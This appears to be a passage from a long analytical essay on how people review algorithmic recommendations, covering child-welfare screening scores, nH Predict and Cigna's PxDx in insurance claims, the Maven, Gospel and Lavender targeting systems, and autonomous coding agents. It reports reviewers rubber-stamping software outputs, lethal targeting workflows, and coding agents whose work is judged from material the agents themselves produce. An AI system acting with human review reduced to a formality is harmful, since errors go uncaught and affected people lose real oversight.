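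Workers did respond to the tool by choosing different reports to screen in. They still screened in about 45% of all reports, probably because the county investigates as many as it has staff for. But among reports whose correct score put them in the mandatory group, the share they screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

Workers also often departed from the tool's score. They screened in 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. They were less successful at catching scores that were too high, and screening rates differed clearly only at the top of the scale.

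These workers may not have noticed anything wrong with the scores. They could still open the county's records, which held the correct history, and they had the information from the call. Workers who relied mainly on those sources and gave the score a little weight would produce the same pattern. This approach would still protect families from a software fault, but it is a different skill from recognising a bad score.

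De-Arteaga and colleagues mostly judged the workers against the tool's own corrected score, which can also be wrong about a child. For a more independent check, they looked at what investigators did next. In the 11-to-15 range, more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low were accepted for services, compared with 15% of the others. This supports the workers' choices, but as in the bail studies, the evidence is incomplete, because nobody visited the families the workers screened out.

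### Judgement or inconsistency

The Allegheny results are the best evidence here that overrides can preserve useful judgement, because officials acted on things they knew that a faulty score left out. Judges in Utah may also have noticed something that the table missed. In the group without the score, 14.0% of people given bail against a recommendation of release were arrested within two years, compared with 9.8% of people whom both the judge and the table would release. But bail itself might have caused some of those arrests, for example if people lost their jobs while in jail, and time in jail could have prevented other arrests. Imai and colleagues warn that such raw comparisons cannot show who decided correctly.

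Other evidence suggests that many overrides depend more on the judge than on the case. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* compares judges who often follow recommendations with judges who rarely do. The first group releases more than three times as many defendants, but the recidivism rate among all the defendants assigned to them is no higher. Racial disparities in detention also shrink as judges follow the recommendations more. The judges' observed characteristics explain only about half of the variation between them.

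RAND's recidivism rate covers everyone assigned to a judge, so it doesn't depend on whom the judge released. If the two groups of judges received similar defendants, the stricter judges detained many people with no visible benefit to public safety. At least 20% of New York City judges also make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to a study by Ashesh Rambachan reported by Courthouse News.

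A general rule for or against overrides would therefore be a mistake. A call worker who can read the correct records has a good reason to depart from a score that used the wrong ones. It is much harder to defend judges who override lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. In the Dane County study, the judge's overrides were not reliably correct. Courts could ask judges to record the fact that led them to depart from a recommendation, then check whether the judges treat that fact the same way in other cases. But requiring reasons only from judges who disagree would also give the recommendation more authority.

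### Why people kept the decision

Of the possible reasons for following a recommendation, these studies come closest to testing whether people do so to avoid the consequences of disagreeing. Albright's result suggests that judges follow a recommendation partly because it protects them from blame. In Allegheny, workers needed a supervisor's approval to disagree with a mandatory label, and they still screened out a third of those reports. The county introduced the scores and the approval rule together, so the rise from 58% to 71% could come from either. Neither setting resembles one in which an employer punishes staff for departing from a forecast, a question that arises in health insurance.

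None of the studies varied how much time officials had or what else they could see. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to the original records and time to inspect them helped the hotline workers, but they say their data cannot test this. They also note that the tool displayed only a number. Listing the score's inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have persuaded workers that they did not need to open the records. Laboratory studies of advice-taking can vary such conditions one at a time, though with less at stake.

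The effect of professional standing is also untested. A judge's independence makes it easier to reject a recommendation, but hotline workers have no comparable protection and rejected many anyway. Standing can also depend on public approval. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* argues that politicised systems for selecting and retaining judges discourage them from following recommendations to release people, which would mean that voters influence these judges more than the software does.

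The Allegheny workers had also learned to assess reports before the tool existed, so they had experience of reading the records without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after August 2016 would do the same, and suggest that new staff may need training to use other sources of information. Their data end in December 2017, when the tool had been in use for less than a year and a half.

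## Length-of-stay forecasts and claim screening in health insurance

A hotline worker in Allegheny County who disagreed with a mandatory label had to ask a supervisor. At one American health insurer, staff say they risked losing their jobs if they departed from forecasts too often.

The forecast estimates how long a patient leaving hospital will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. The patients have Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled Americans. The government pays the insurer a set amount per member, so the insurer saves money on every day of care it does not cover.

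naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages these stays for UnitedHealth's own plans and for other insurers. Its staff make two kinds of decision. In prior authorisation, they decide before a stay begins whether the insurer will pay for it. In a continued-stay review, they decide whether it will go on paying.

### What nH Predict estimates

naviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares each patient with a database of six million earlier patients. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, describe a case manager entering a man's diagnoses and answering questions such as how much trouble he had eating with a spoon. The man was in his eighties, with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease. The software estimated a stay of 17 days.

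It also estimates how much function the patient will regain, how intensive the therapy will be, how likely they are to return to hospital and how much help they will need afterwards, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). Staff can use this information to order safety equipment or arrange home care in time. Several former employees told Ross and Herman that they found it helpful.

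The software predicts how long similar people stayed, which may not be how long this patient needs. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies algorithmic bias, points out that length of stay also depends on family support, the patient's home and money. If somebody went home because the money ran out, the data show only a short stay. When Ross and Herman reported on nH Predict, naviHealth had published no study of the software's accuracy.

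Even a good accuracy figure could be misleading, because the forecast is also right if the insurer stops paying on the predicted day and the patient then goes home. If naviHealth adds that stay to its database, later predicted stays may be shorter.

### From a guide to a target

About 1,500 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, handle naviHealth's continued-stay reviews. They can approve more days but cannot refuse them. If a coordinator cannot establish that a patient still qualifies, the case goes to one of about 122 doctors. UnitedHealth says that only these doctors refuse coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict.

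The company also said in sworn statements that nH Predict helps coordinators set the date of each review, although the coordinator makes the final decision on the schedule. The forecast can therefore have some effective authority even if the doctor never sees it. A patient reviewed on day 17 may lose coverage that day, whereas if the review had been set for day 25, nobody would have raised the question until then.

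Former employees told Ross and Herman that managers began to treat the predicted discharge date as a target after UnitedHealth's Optum division took over naviHealth. Internal documents show that in 2022 naviHealth expected case managers to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the forecast days. In 2023 it lowered the limit to less than 1%, which it could do without changing the software. If the software predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could add up to no more than 101 days.

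Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked as a case manager, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. A training document also told staff that when a nurse argued that a patient was unsafe to leave, they should say the forecast already took severity into account and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?"

UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not encourage employees to use a tool to deny care. It says the target is based on company-wide data and is one of several performance measures, and that supervisors look for possible reasons when it is missed. The internal documents are good evidence that the target existed, but the evidence that managers enforced it harshly comes from a handful of former employees, most of them anonymous.

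Some evidence also suggests that the doctors were not always an independent check. In 2021, coordinators complained that a doctor kept overturning their recommendations for continued care. A supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager later said that naviHealth was unaware of such complaints and that it trained its doctors to read every document in a case.

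In an earlier case, from 2019, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still couldn't dress herself or push a walker without help. A naviHealth medical director had cited the forecast in asserting that she no longer qualified for coverage. A judge later found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. The case predates UnitedHealth's purchase of naviHealth, but the director's use of the forecast is hard to reconcile with the claim that the doctors do not rely on the software.

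### How an average restricts individual decisions

The limit applies to all of a coordinator's patients together, so the days available to one patient depend on how quickly the others recover. For example, if a coordinator has ten patients with widely differing needs and the software forecasts ten days for each, the extra time available to a patient who needs longer depends on how many days the others leave unused.

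| Patients | Days forecast | Days needed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four who recover quickly | 40 | 28 | −12 |
| Four who recover as forecast | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Two with complications | 20 | 36 | +16 |
| Total | 100 | 104 | +4 |

Under the 1% limit, the patients can use 101 days in total. Even if everyone leaves as soon as they are ready, they will use 104. If the four quick patients stay until the forecast date because their reviews take place then, the total rises to 116. To meet the target, the coordinator would then have to give the two patients with complications only one of the 16 extra days they need between them.

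A forecast that is right on average does not solve this problem. One case manager whom Ross and Herman interviewed had 27 patients. Suppose each has a forecast of 17 days, and actual needs vary around it with a standard deviation of seven days. The forecasts add up to 459 days, so the 1% limit allows fewer than five extra days. But if the patients' needs are independent, their total has a standard deviation of 7 × √27, or about 36 days. A coordinator who approved exactly the days that patients needed would miss the 1% target about 45% of the time, and the 3% target about 35% of the time.

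With 10,000 patients, the differences would largely cancel out, and the same careful approvals would miss the 1% target less than once in 100 times. A company-wide limit could therefore be a reasonable check on whether stays were drifting from the forecasts. Applied to a single coordinator, the limit mostly measures which patients happened to arrive. Ross and Herman describe an internal presentation that tracked case managers against the 1% target each month.

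The 2023 target also counted short stays, including those of patients who soon went back to hospital. If a patient with a 17-day forecast returns to hospital after three days, the coordinator's figures improve, leaving 14 more days for everyone else.

### The Lokken lawsuit

In November 2023, patients and the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth over the nH Predict software. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, whose coverage in a nursing facility ended after about 19 days. In *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents*, the plaintiffs' lawyers, Riebel, Asp and colleagues (2026), allege that the software's recommendations dictate coverage and that UnitedHealth disciplines or fires employees who depart from them.

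Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws behind them. Two contract claims survived. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the plaintiffs say software made them instead.

In a later dispute over evidence, UnitedHealth argued that the coordinators' targets were irrelevant because coordinators cannot refuse coverage. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected that argument in its March *Order* (2026). The order requires UnitedHealth to hand over records dating back to November 2017 on how it evaluated coordinators as well as doctors. UnitedHealth must also produce documents on whether its developers designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, but not the tool's source code or underlying data.

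On 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the lawsuit and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. The amendment concerns a filed-rate defence, according to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026). This defence limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has accepted. The case was still at the evidence stage, and the court had deferred the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

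The plaintiffs may have trouble winning on formal authority alone if a doctor signed every refusal. The records on targets could help them argue that the doctor did not really make the decision.

### What the denial rates show

In October 2024, a US Senate subcommittee reported on how the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers handled post-acute care (care after a hospital stay). It found that UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of requests for such care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022 (cited in Riebel et al.). Blumenthal (2025), the subcommittee's senior Democrat, noted in a letter to UnitedHealthcare that insurers had told the subcommittee that predictive technologies did not have final authority over denials.

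The rise is large, but several things changed over the same period. naviHealth began working for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, UnitedHealth bought the company in May 2020, and the COVID-19 pandemic affected both hospitals and nursing homes. The overall rate also covers rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use nH Predict.

The figures also cannot be used to judge the deviation targets, because they count refusals to pay for a stay before it starts, while the targets concern how long a stay lasts. An insurer could cut stays short without refusing any admissions.

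A later change allows a rough test of the software's role in admissions. Until May 2023, naviHealth's staff ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request for nursing care to a doctor, according to UnitedHealth's sworn statements. They then stopped using it in prior authorisation. If the report had been causing many of the denials, the denial rate should have fallen. Two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare that the rate was 12.6% in 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024. This compares one month with a whole year, but it suggests that the coverage rules, the training or the incentives mattered more than the report.

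The June 2024 figure comes from an investigation by the health department's inspector general, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026). It covers 19 insurers, which together denied 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed.

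At these rates, 1,000 requests lead to 120 denials, about 22 appeals and about 21 reversals. Nobody challenges the other 98 denials. This doesn't mean that 95% of those were also mistakes, because people probably appeal when their case is strong, and some appeals may include documents that the first reviewer never had. But an insurer that learns of its errors only through appeals will miss many of them.

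naviHealth handled half of all the requests and denied 14%, according to AHA, the American Hospital Association. Insurers that reviewed requests themselves denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%. The gap could come from naviHealth's methods or from the patients and plans it handles. For nursing-home residents, the senators' letter puts naviHealth's denial rate nearly 50% above that of other Medicare Advantage insurers.

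### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna, another large insurer, kept doctors in the process but gave them almost nothing to do. Its PxDx system checks whether Cigna accepts the test or procedure on a claim for the listed diagnosis, and marks the claim for denial if it doesn't. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

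Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 5,000 hours if they had spent one minute on each claim.

Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for routine, inexpensive procedures. It also said the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. The reply is partly fair, because a doctor may learn little from a patient's file if the only question is whether two codes match. But in that case, the people who wrote the list made the decision, and the doctor's signature added nothing. A denial after treatment can still leave the patient with the bill.

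Cigna effectively let PxDx decide claims by giving them to its doctors in batches and accepting signatures without a review. This required neither a learned model nor a deviation target.

### Who earns money from a refusal

Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 per stay in a skilled nursing facility in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. naviHealth originally offered to manage patients' care for 60 to 90 days after they left the hospital and share any savings with the insurer. The company's price rose from $410 million in 2015 to $2.5 billion in 2020. Optum executives later reported average savings of more than 20% per episode of care, and Ross and Herman estimated that UnitedHealth saves several hundred million dollars a year.

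Savings are not evidence that an insurer wrongly refused care, because nursing homes have long profited from keeping patients longer than necessary, and many patients would rather recover at home, where the risk of infection is lower. But an insurer that gains from shorter stays has little financial reason to find out when its forecasts are too low.

The US government has introduced a similar incentive into traditional Medicare, which had rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 it began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI and other software to screen requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for quality measures. A licensed clinician must review a request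 before a company can recommend against payment.

A company that keeps 10% of the savings earns $500 by refusing a $5,000 operation and nothing by approving it. If a clinician spends another half-hour on the file and discovers that the patient qualifies, the company pays for the clinician's time and loses the $500. Audits and quality adjustments can offset this incentive, but only if they are likely to catch a wrongful refusal and cost the company more than it gained.

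Lower spending would be weak evidence that WISeR works, since wrongful refusals also reduce spending. Medicare could learn more by having independent clinicians review a random sample of refusals and approvals, including refusals that nobody appealed.

### Rules that require a clinician

Federal rules require a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise to review a Medicare Advantage denial based on medical necessity. In April 2023, regulators added that insurers must consider the individual patient's circumstances and may not rely on software that ignores them. Under guidance from February 2024, an insurer may use software like nH Predict to help predict the length of a stay, but it cannot end coverage because of the prediction alone and must first reassess the patient's condition.

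California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. It also bars insurers from using software that bases its determination solely on data about a group. This would seriously restrict forecasts drawn from similar patients, but the law probably does not apply to Medicare Advantage, since federal law overrides most state regulation of those plans. The court in the Lokken case dismissed most of the claims for the same reason.

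Newer state laws go further in dividing the work between people and software. Texas prohibits insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a denial, even in part. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source.

None of these rules sets a minimum review time or mentions targets for staying close to a forecast, but they may still cover some of these practices indirectly. A doctor who signs 50 denials without opening a file has not reviewed each one individually, so a system like PxDx would be hard to defend under Arizona's law. Targets for staying close to a forecast are harder to challenge because they may apply only to coordinators, who never deny anything. The doctor can examine each file properly and still see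 only the requests that coordinators under pressure chose to make.

Regulators could address this by requiring insurers to disclose any performance measure that refers to a software forecast, along with the median time doctors spend on a denial. They could also prohibit insurers from applying such measures to individual staff. The senators took a step in this direction in their letter of July 2026, in which they asked UnitedHealthcare whether software can make final denials and what the company does to prevent software from "unduly influencing the work of human clinicians".

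## Target identification in war

Nobody can reverse an air strike, so any check on the target has to happen beforehand. Military software now finds possible targets in satellite images and drone video much faster than analysts can. Officers still approve the strikes, but the software can find more possible targets than they have time to examine.

### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

The US Defense Department began Project Maven in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. Drones in Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded more video than trained analysts could watch, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Satellites made the backlog worse. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Google, an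 early partner, withdrew from Maven in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over.

The early program labelled objects in video. Today's Maven Smart System puts satellite images, drone video, radar and intelligence reports on one map. Yellow boxes mark possible targets, such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another part of the program recommends aircraft and munitions for the strike, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. In public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target, compares the options by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen.

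The system now also includes language models, which let analysts ask questions in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models made targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from image recognition.

Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. Human review matters because the software, Maven, makes many mistakes. In US military tests reported by Tech Brew, Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects as of 2024, compared with about 84% for human analysts, though it may have improved since.

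Suppose 600 of 1,000 detections are right, and a reviewer correctly judges 84% of both the right and the wrong ones. The reviewer approves 504 correct detections and 64 false ones, so about 11% of the approved detections are wrong. If the reviewer approves everything, 40% are wrong. Even a correct detection only establishes what an object is, so a truck correctly labeled as a truck may belong to a farmer.

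### Maven in the Iran war

The United States began its air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. CSIS says Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before the system existed.

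It is unclear how much of that increase came from Maven, because the number of strikes also depends on aircraft, munitions and the targets that planners prepared before the war. Park reports in *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* that the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after the tenth day. Crews needed rest, aircraft needed maintenance, and planners had probably used up much of their original list. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, officials credited Maven with helping to plan and coordinate 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well the system performed in the war.

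On the first day, a strike hit a primary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students, according to Klare. The New York Times, citing US officials, reported that an investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding does not show whether Maven had marked the building or how carefully anyone had checked it.

In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record by the end of September, a status that gives it stable long-term funding. More than 100,000 personnel now use it, up from about 20,000 in May 2025, according to Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Wider licensing for the Marine Corps took effect on 1 October, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. Many Maven users do not work on targeting, because the Pentagon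 also uses the system for logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*.

### How long a reviewer has

The average time available to review each candidate target is the reviewers' total working time divided by the number of candidates. In an exercise series in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps ran a targeting cell of about 20 people who used Maven. If each person worked 12 hours a day, the cell would have 240 hours, or 864,000 seconds, of working time per day.

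| Candidates a day | Time for each if all 20 people review | Time for each if 5 of the 20 review |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 29 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1,000 | 14 minutes | 3 minutes 36 seconds |
| 24,000 | 36 seconds | 9 seconds |

The first two rows use reported numbers of targets struck in Iran. The third assumes that Maven makes 1,000 recommendations an hour all day. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, head of the agency that then ran part of the program, says it can reach that rate. The table also assumes a 12-hour day and five reviewers, and it uses one exercise cell to represent a war in which many headquarters took part, so it does not estimate how long anyone spent on a target in Iran.

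The table could be wrong about Iran for other reasons. Analysts may have spent days on some of the first 1,000 targets before the war began. On the other hand, reviewers also have to examine the candidates they reject, so 500 strikes might require examining 1,000 candidates.

CSIS cites an assessment that the 20 people in the exercise matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the two cells handled the same number of targets, human time per target fell by 99%. Much of the eliminated time had probably been spent on clerical work. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

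If Cukor's percentages applied to the Iraq cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 people working on nothing else. A cell of 20 would then have at most a third as much time to think about each target, even if software did all the gathering. Cukor recalled these percentages from memory, so the result is only a rough guide. But it suggests that a commander who removed nearly all the clerical work could preserve the time for judgement by keeping 60 analysts, or 3% of the old staff, instead of 20.

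### Gospel and Lavender

RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* notes that reports about AI in the Iran campaign quickly drew comparisons with Israel's targeting in Gaza. Israel's military has acknowledged using a system called Gospel, which recommends sites such as buildings for attack. In November 2023 the military said on its website that it aimed for a complete match between the system's recommendation and an analyst's own identification. A high match rate would be reassuring if analysts made their identifications before seeing the system's recommendations, but it could also mean that they had stopped disagreeing with the system.

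A former Israeli chief of staff said that one AI system, usually taken to be Gospel, could generate around 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 per year previously. At that rate, the same staff would have to examine as many targets every 12 hours as they used to in a year.

Lavender is an Israeli military system that marks people as suspected militants. Most of what the public knows about it comes from an investigation that the journalist Yuval Abraham published in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that the system scored almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. The number depended on the score threshold, and a broader definition of a militant added police officers and civil defence workers.

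The officers said the army checked a random sample of several hundred marked people early in the war and found that about 90% were correctly identified. It then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and said he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

The Israeli military replied that it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people forces could attack. It described its information systems as "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process", and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

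| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Israel uses Gospel to recommend targets | Documented: the military has confirmed it |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Alleged by unnamed officers |
| An officer spent about 20 seconds per person | Alleged by an unnamed officer |
| About 10% of the marked people were wrongly identified | Alleged, based on an internal sample that nobody has published |
| Lavender predicts who is a militant | Disputed: the military says it is a database |
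| Analysts examined each target independently | Disputed: the military says its rules require this, while officers describe a brief check |

Abraham's sources had direct experience of the work, and several gave similar accounts, so the investigation is serious evidence, though outsiders cannot check it against the military's records. The two sides are also partly describing different things, since an army can have a rule requiring independent examination while its officers spend 20 seconds on each name. Their accounts are irreconcilable only on what Lavender does.

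If the reported figures are right, reviewing all 37,000 people would have taken about 206 hours. Twenty reviewers working 12 hours a day could have finished in less than a day. At ten minutes per person, the same team would have needed about 26 days, and 200 reviewers would have needed less than three. The short reviews were therefore probably as much a result of choices about staff and pace as of the number of names. Each review took longer than the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on a claim, but far more was at stake.

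A 10% error rate would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked, though not necessarily attacked. Commanders could use the sample to estimate roughly how many names were wrong, but not which ones. An officer who only confirms that the target is a man cannot detect these errors, because a wrongly marked man also passes that check.

### Speed and verification

Speed can save lives in war. A missile launcher may move or fire while analysts are still comparing files, and an army that takes an hour to respond may lose soldiers or fail to protect a city. Intelligence also goes out of date, so a faster strike may be less likely to hit a building after the military has left and civilians have moved in.

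Opponents are also trying to speed up their targeting. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes three to six people working on a single drone strike in Ukraine, and says Russia has come closest to a drone that can operate without a human link. It argues that the United States must experiment with autonomy now, because waiting lets Russia learn faster. Human approval takes a growing share of the delay when the other steps become faster, as the Amdahl calculation predicts.

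International humanitarian law requires an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol, but many states regard its main targeting rules as binding on everyone.

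Verification time depends on the target. Twenty seconds may be enough to recognise a tank in an empty desert. Deciding whether a man belongs to an armed group may require knowing who has been using his phone or whether another man has the same name, which a reviewer cannot learn from his score. The reviewer also has to consider who else is nearby.

The word "feasible" allows for urgency, so a unit under fire can do less checking than planners who have a week. But it also means that better software can increase the amount of checking the law requires. If Maven saves analysts hours of data collection, commanders can use some of those hours for verification. The urgency of hitting a moving launcher does not justify a hurried check on a building that has stood in the same place for years.

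Software could also help verify targets. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing proposed targets with public sites such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Such a check might catch a school that a military database still lists as part of a base. It would add to reviewers' workload but direct their time to the doubtful cases.

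### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify how long that judgment should take or how many targets one person may approve.

The directive calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon may find possible targets, point them out and decide when to fire, but it engages only targets that an operator has selected. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use, although a deputy secretary can waive this if there is an urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons don't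 need this review. Lawfare points out that the directive bans no particular kind of weapon, contrary to a common belief.

Software that only recommends targets and is separate from a weapon appears to fall outside the directive, which excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". If the software is built into a weapon, the directive's rules on design and testing apply, but the senior review is usually not required. In either case, the directive does not address whether an operator who accepts a recommendation in 20 seconds has really selected the target.

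*Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to any software that can select and engage targets by itself. This would cover a program that commands drones without an operator, but not one whose every recommendation is quickly approved by a human. The definition would therefore not address the problem described in the Lavender reports.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised some of the directive's definitions and noted that dozens of countries were interested in a treaty requiring "meaningful human control". That phrase sounds stricter than the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment", but a treaty using it would also need rules on time, information and workload to settle whether a 20-second check was enough.

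### Revisions and disputes in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), says that commanders remain accountable for the use of AI and that AI systems must be controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a person could do without approving each strike first. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that some Democrats in Congress feared the administration wanted to weaken safety protocols and human input. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for a narrower update to the definitions.

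The military had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without publishing it. Bloomberg reported that the document says people currently initiate actions, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, but warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official responded that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, so the response does not contradict what the document says about future systems.

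The Pentagon also had a dispute with Anthropic, whose model Claude had provided Maven's language functions. In talks over a 2025 contract, the Pentagon wanted to allow "any lawful use" and to remove restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons, and the company wanted people to make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court, and the results were mixed when CSIS described the case. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply their technology for classified networks.

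The Pentagon is concerned that a private company could restrict, in the middle of a war, a system that soldiers depend on. NSPM-11 therefore requires that no company be able to disable or degrade such a system. It also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

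Anthropic's restriction would have kept Claude out of weapons that fire without human approval. But Claude was already part of Maven during the Iran war, and according to CSIS's description, the disputed terms did not limit how many targets an officer could approve in an hour.

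## From code completion to software agents

The Pentagon says that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself, but many programmers already let AI act by itself on their code, at least for a while. In 2021 it could suggest the next line. By 2026 programmers could give it a task, leave it running for hours and come back to a finished change. Coding software went from tool AI to agentic AI through additions that each saved the developer some work.

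### From a suggested line to an unattended task

In June 2021 GitHub, a company that hosts code for developers, released a preview of Copilot, which it had built with OpenAI (GitHub, 2021). As a developer typed, Copilot suggested whole lines or functions. A suggestion had no effect until the developer accepted it, and the developer still had to run the program to see whether it worked. Later products took over more of these steps.

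| Stage | What the software does | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Suggests the next line or function | Accepts or ignores it |
| Chat | Answers questions and writes passages of code | Copies useful passages into the program |
| Editing with approval | Proposes changes to several files | Approves or rejects the changes |
| Running commands | Edits files, runs tests and reacts to the results | Approves commands or lets them run, and can interrupt |
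| Unattended work | Works on a separate computer, sometimes for hours | Sets the task and reviews the result |

One product often offers both code completion and agents, so usage figures show which developers choose. Truell (2026) reports in *The third era of AI software development* that in March 2025 the code editor Cursor had about 2.5 times as many users of its completion feature as of its agents. By February 2026, it had twice as many agent users as completion users. Gwern predicted a shift in this direction, and it happened even though completion was useful and gave developers full control.

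Cursor's newest agents each run on a virtual machine in the cloud, so a developer can start several and do something else. When an agent finishes, it returns logs, video recordings and a live preview of the program instead of a list of changed lines. Truell presents this as a quicker way to review the work, and it probably is, but the developer then judges the change by material the agent produced, possibly without reading the code.

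### How text becomes action

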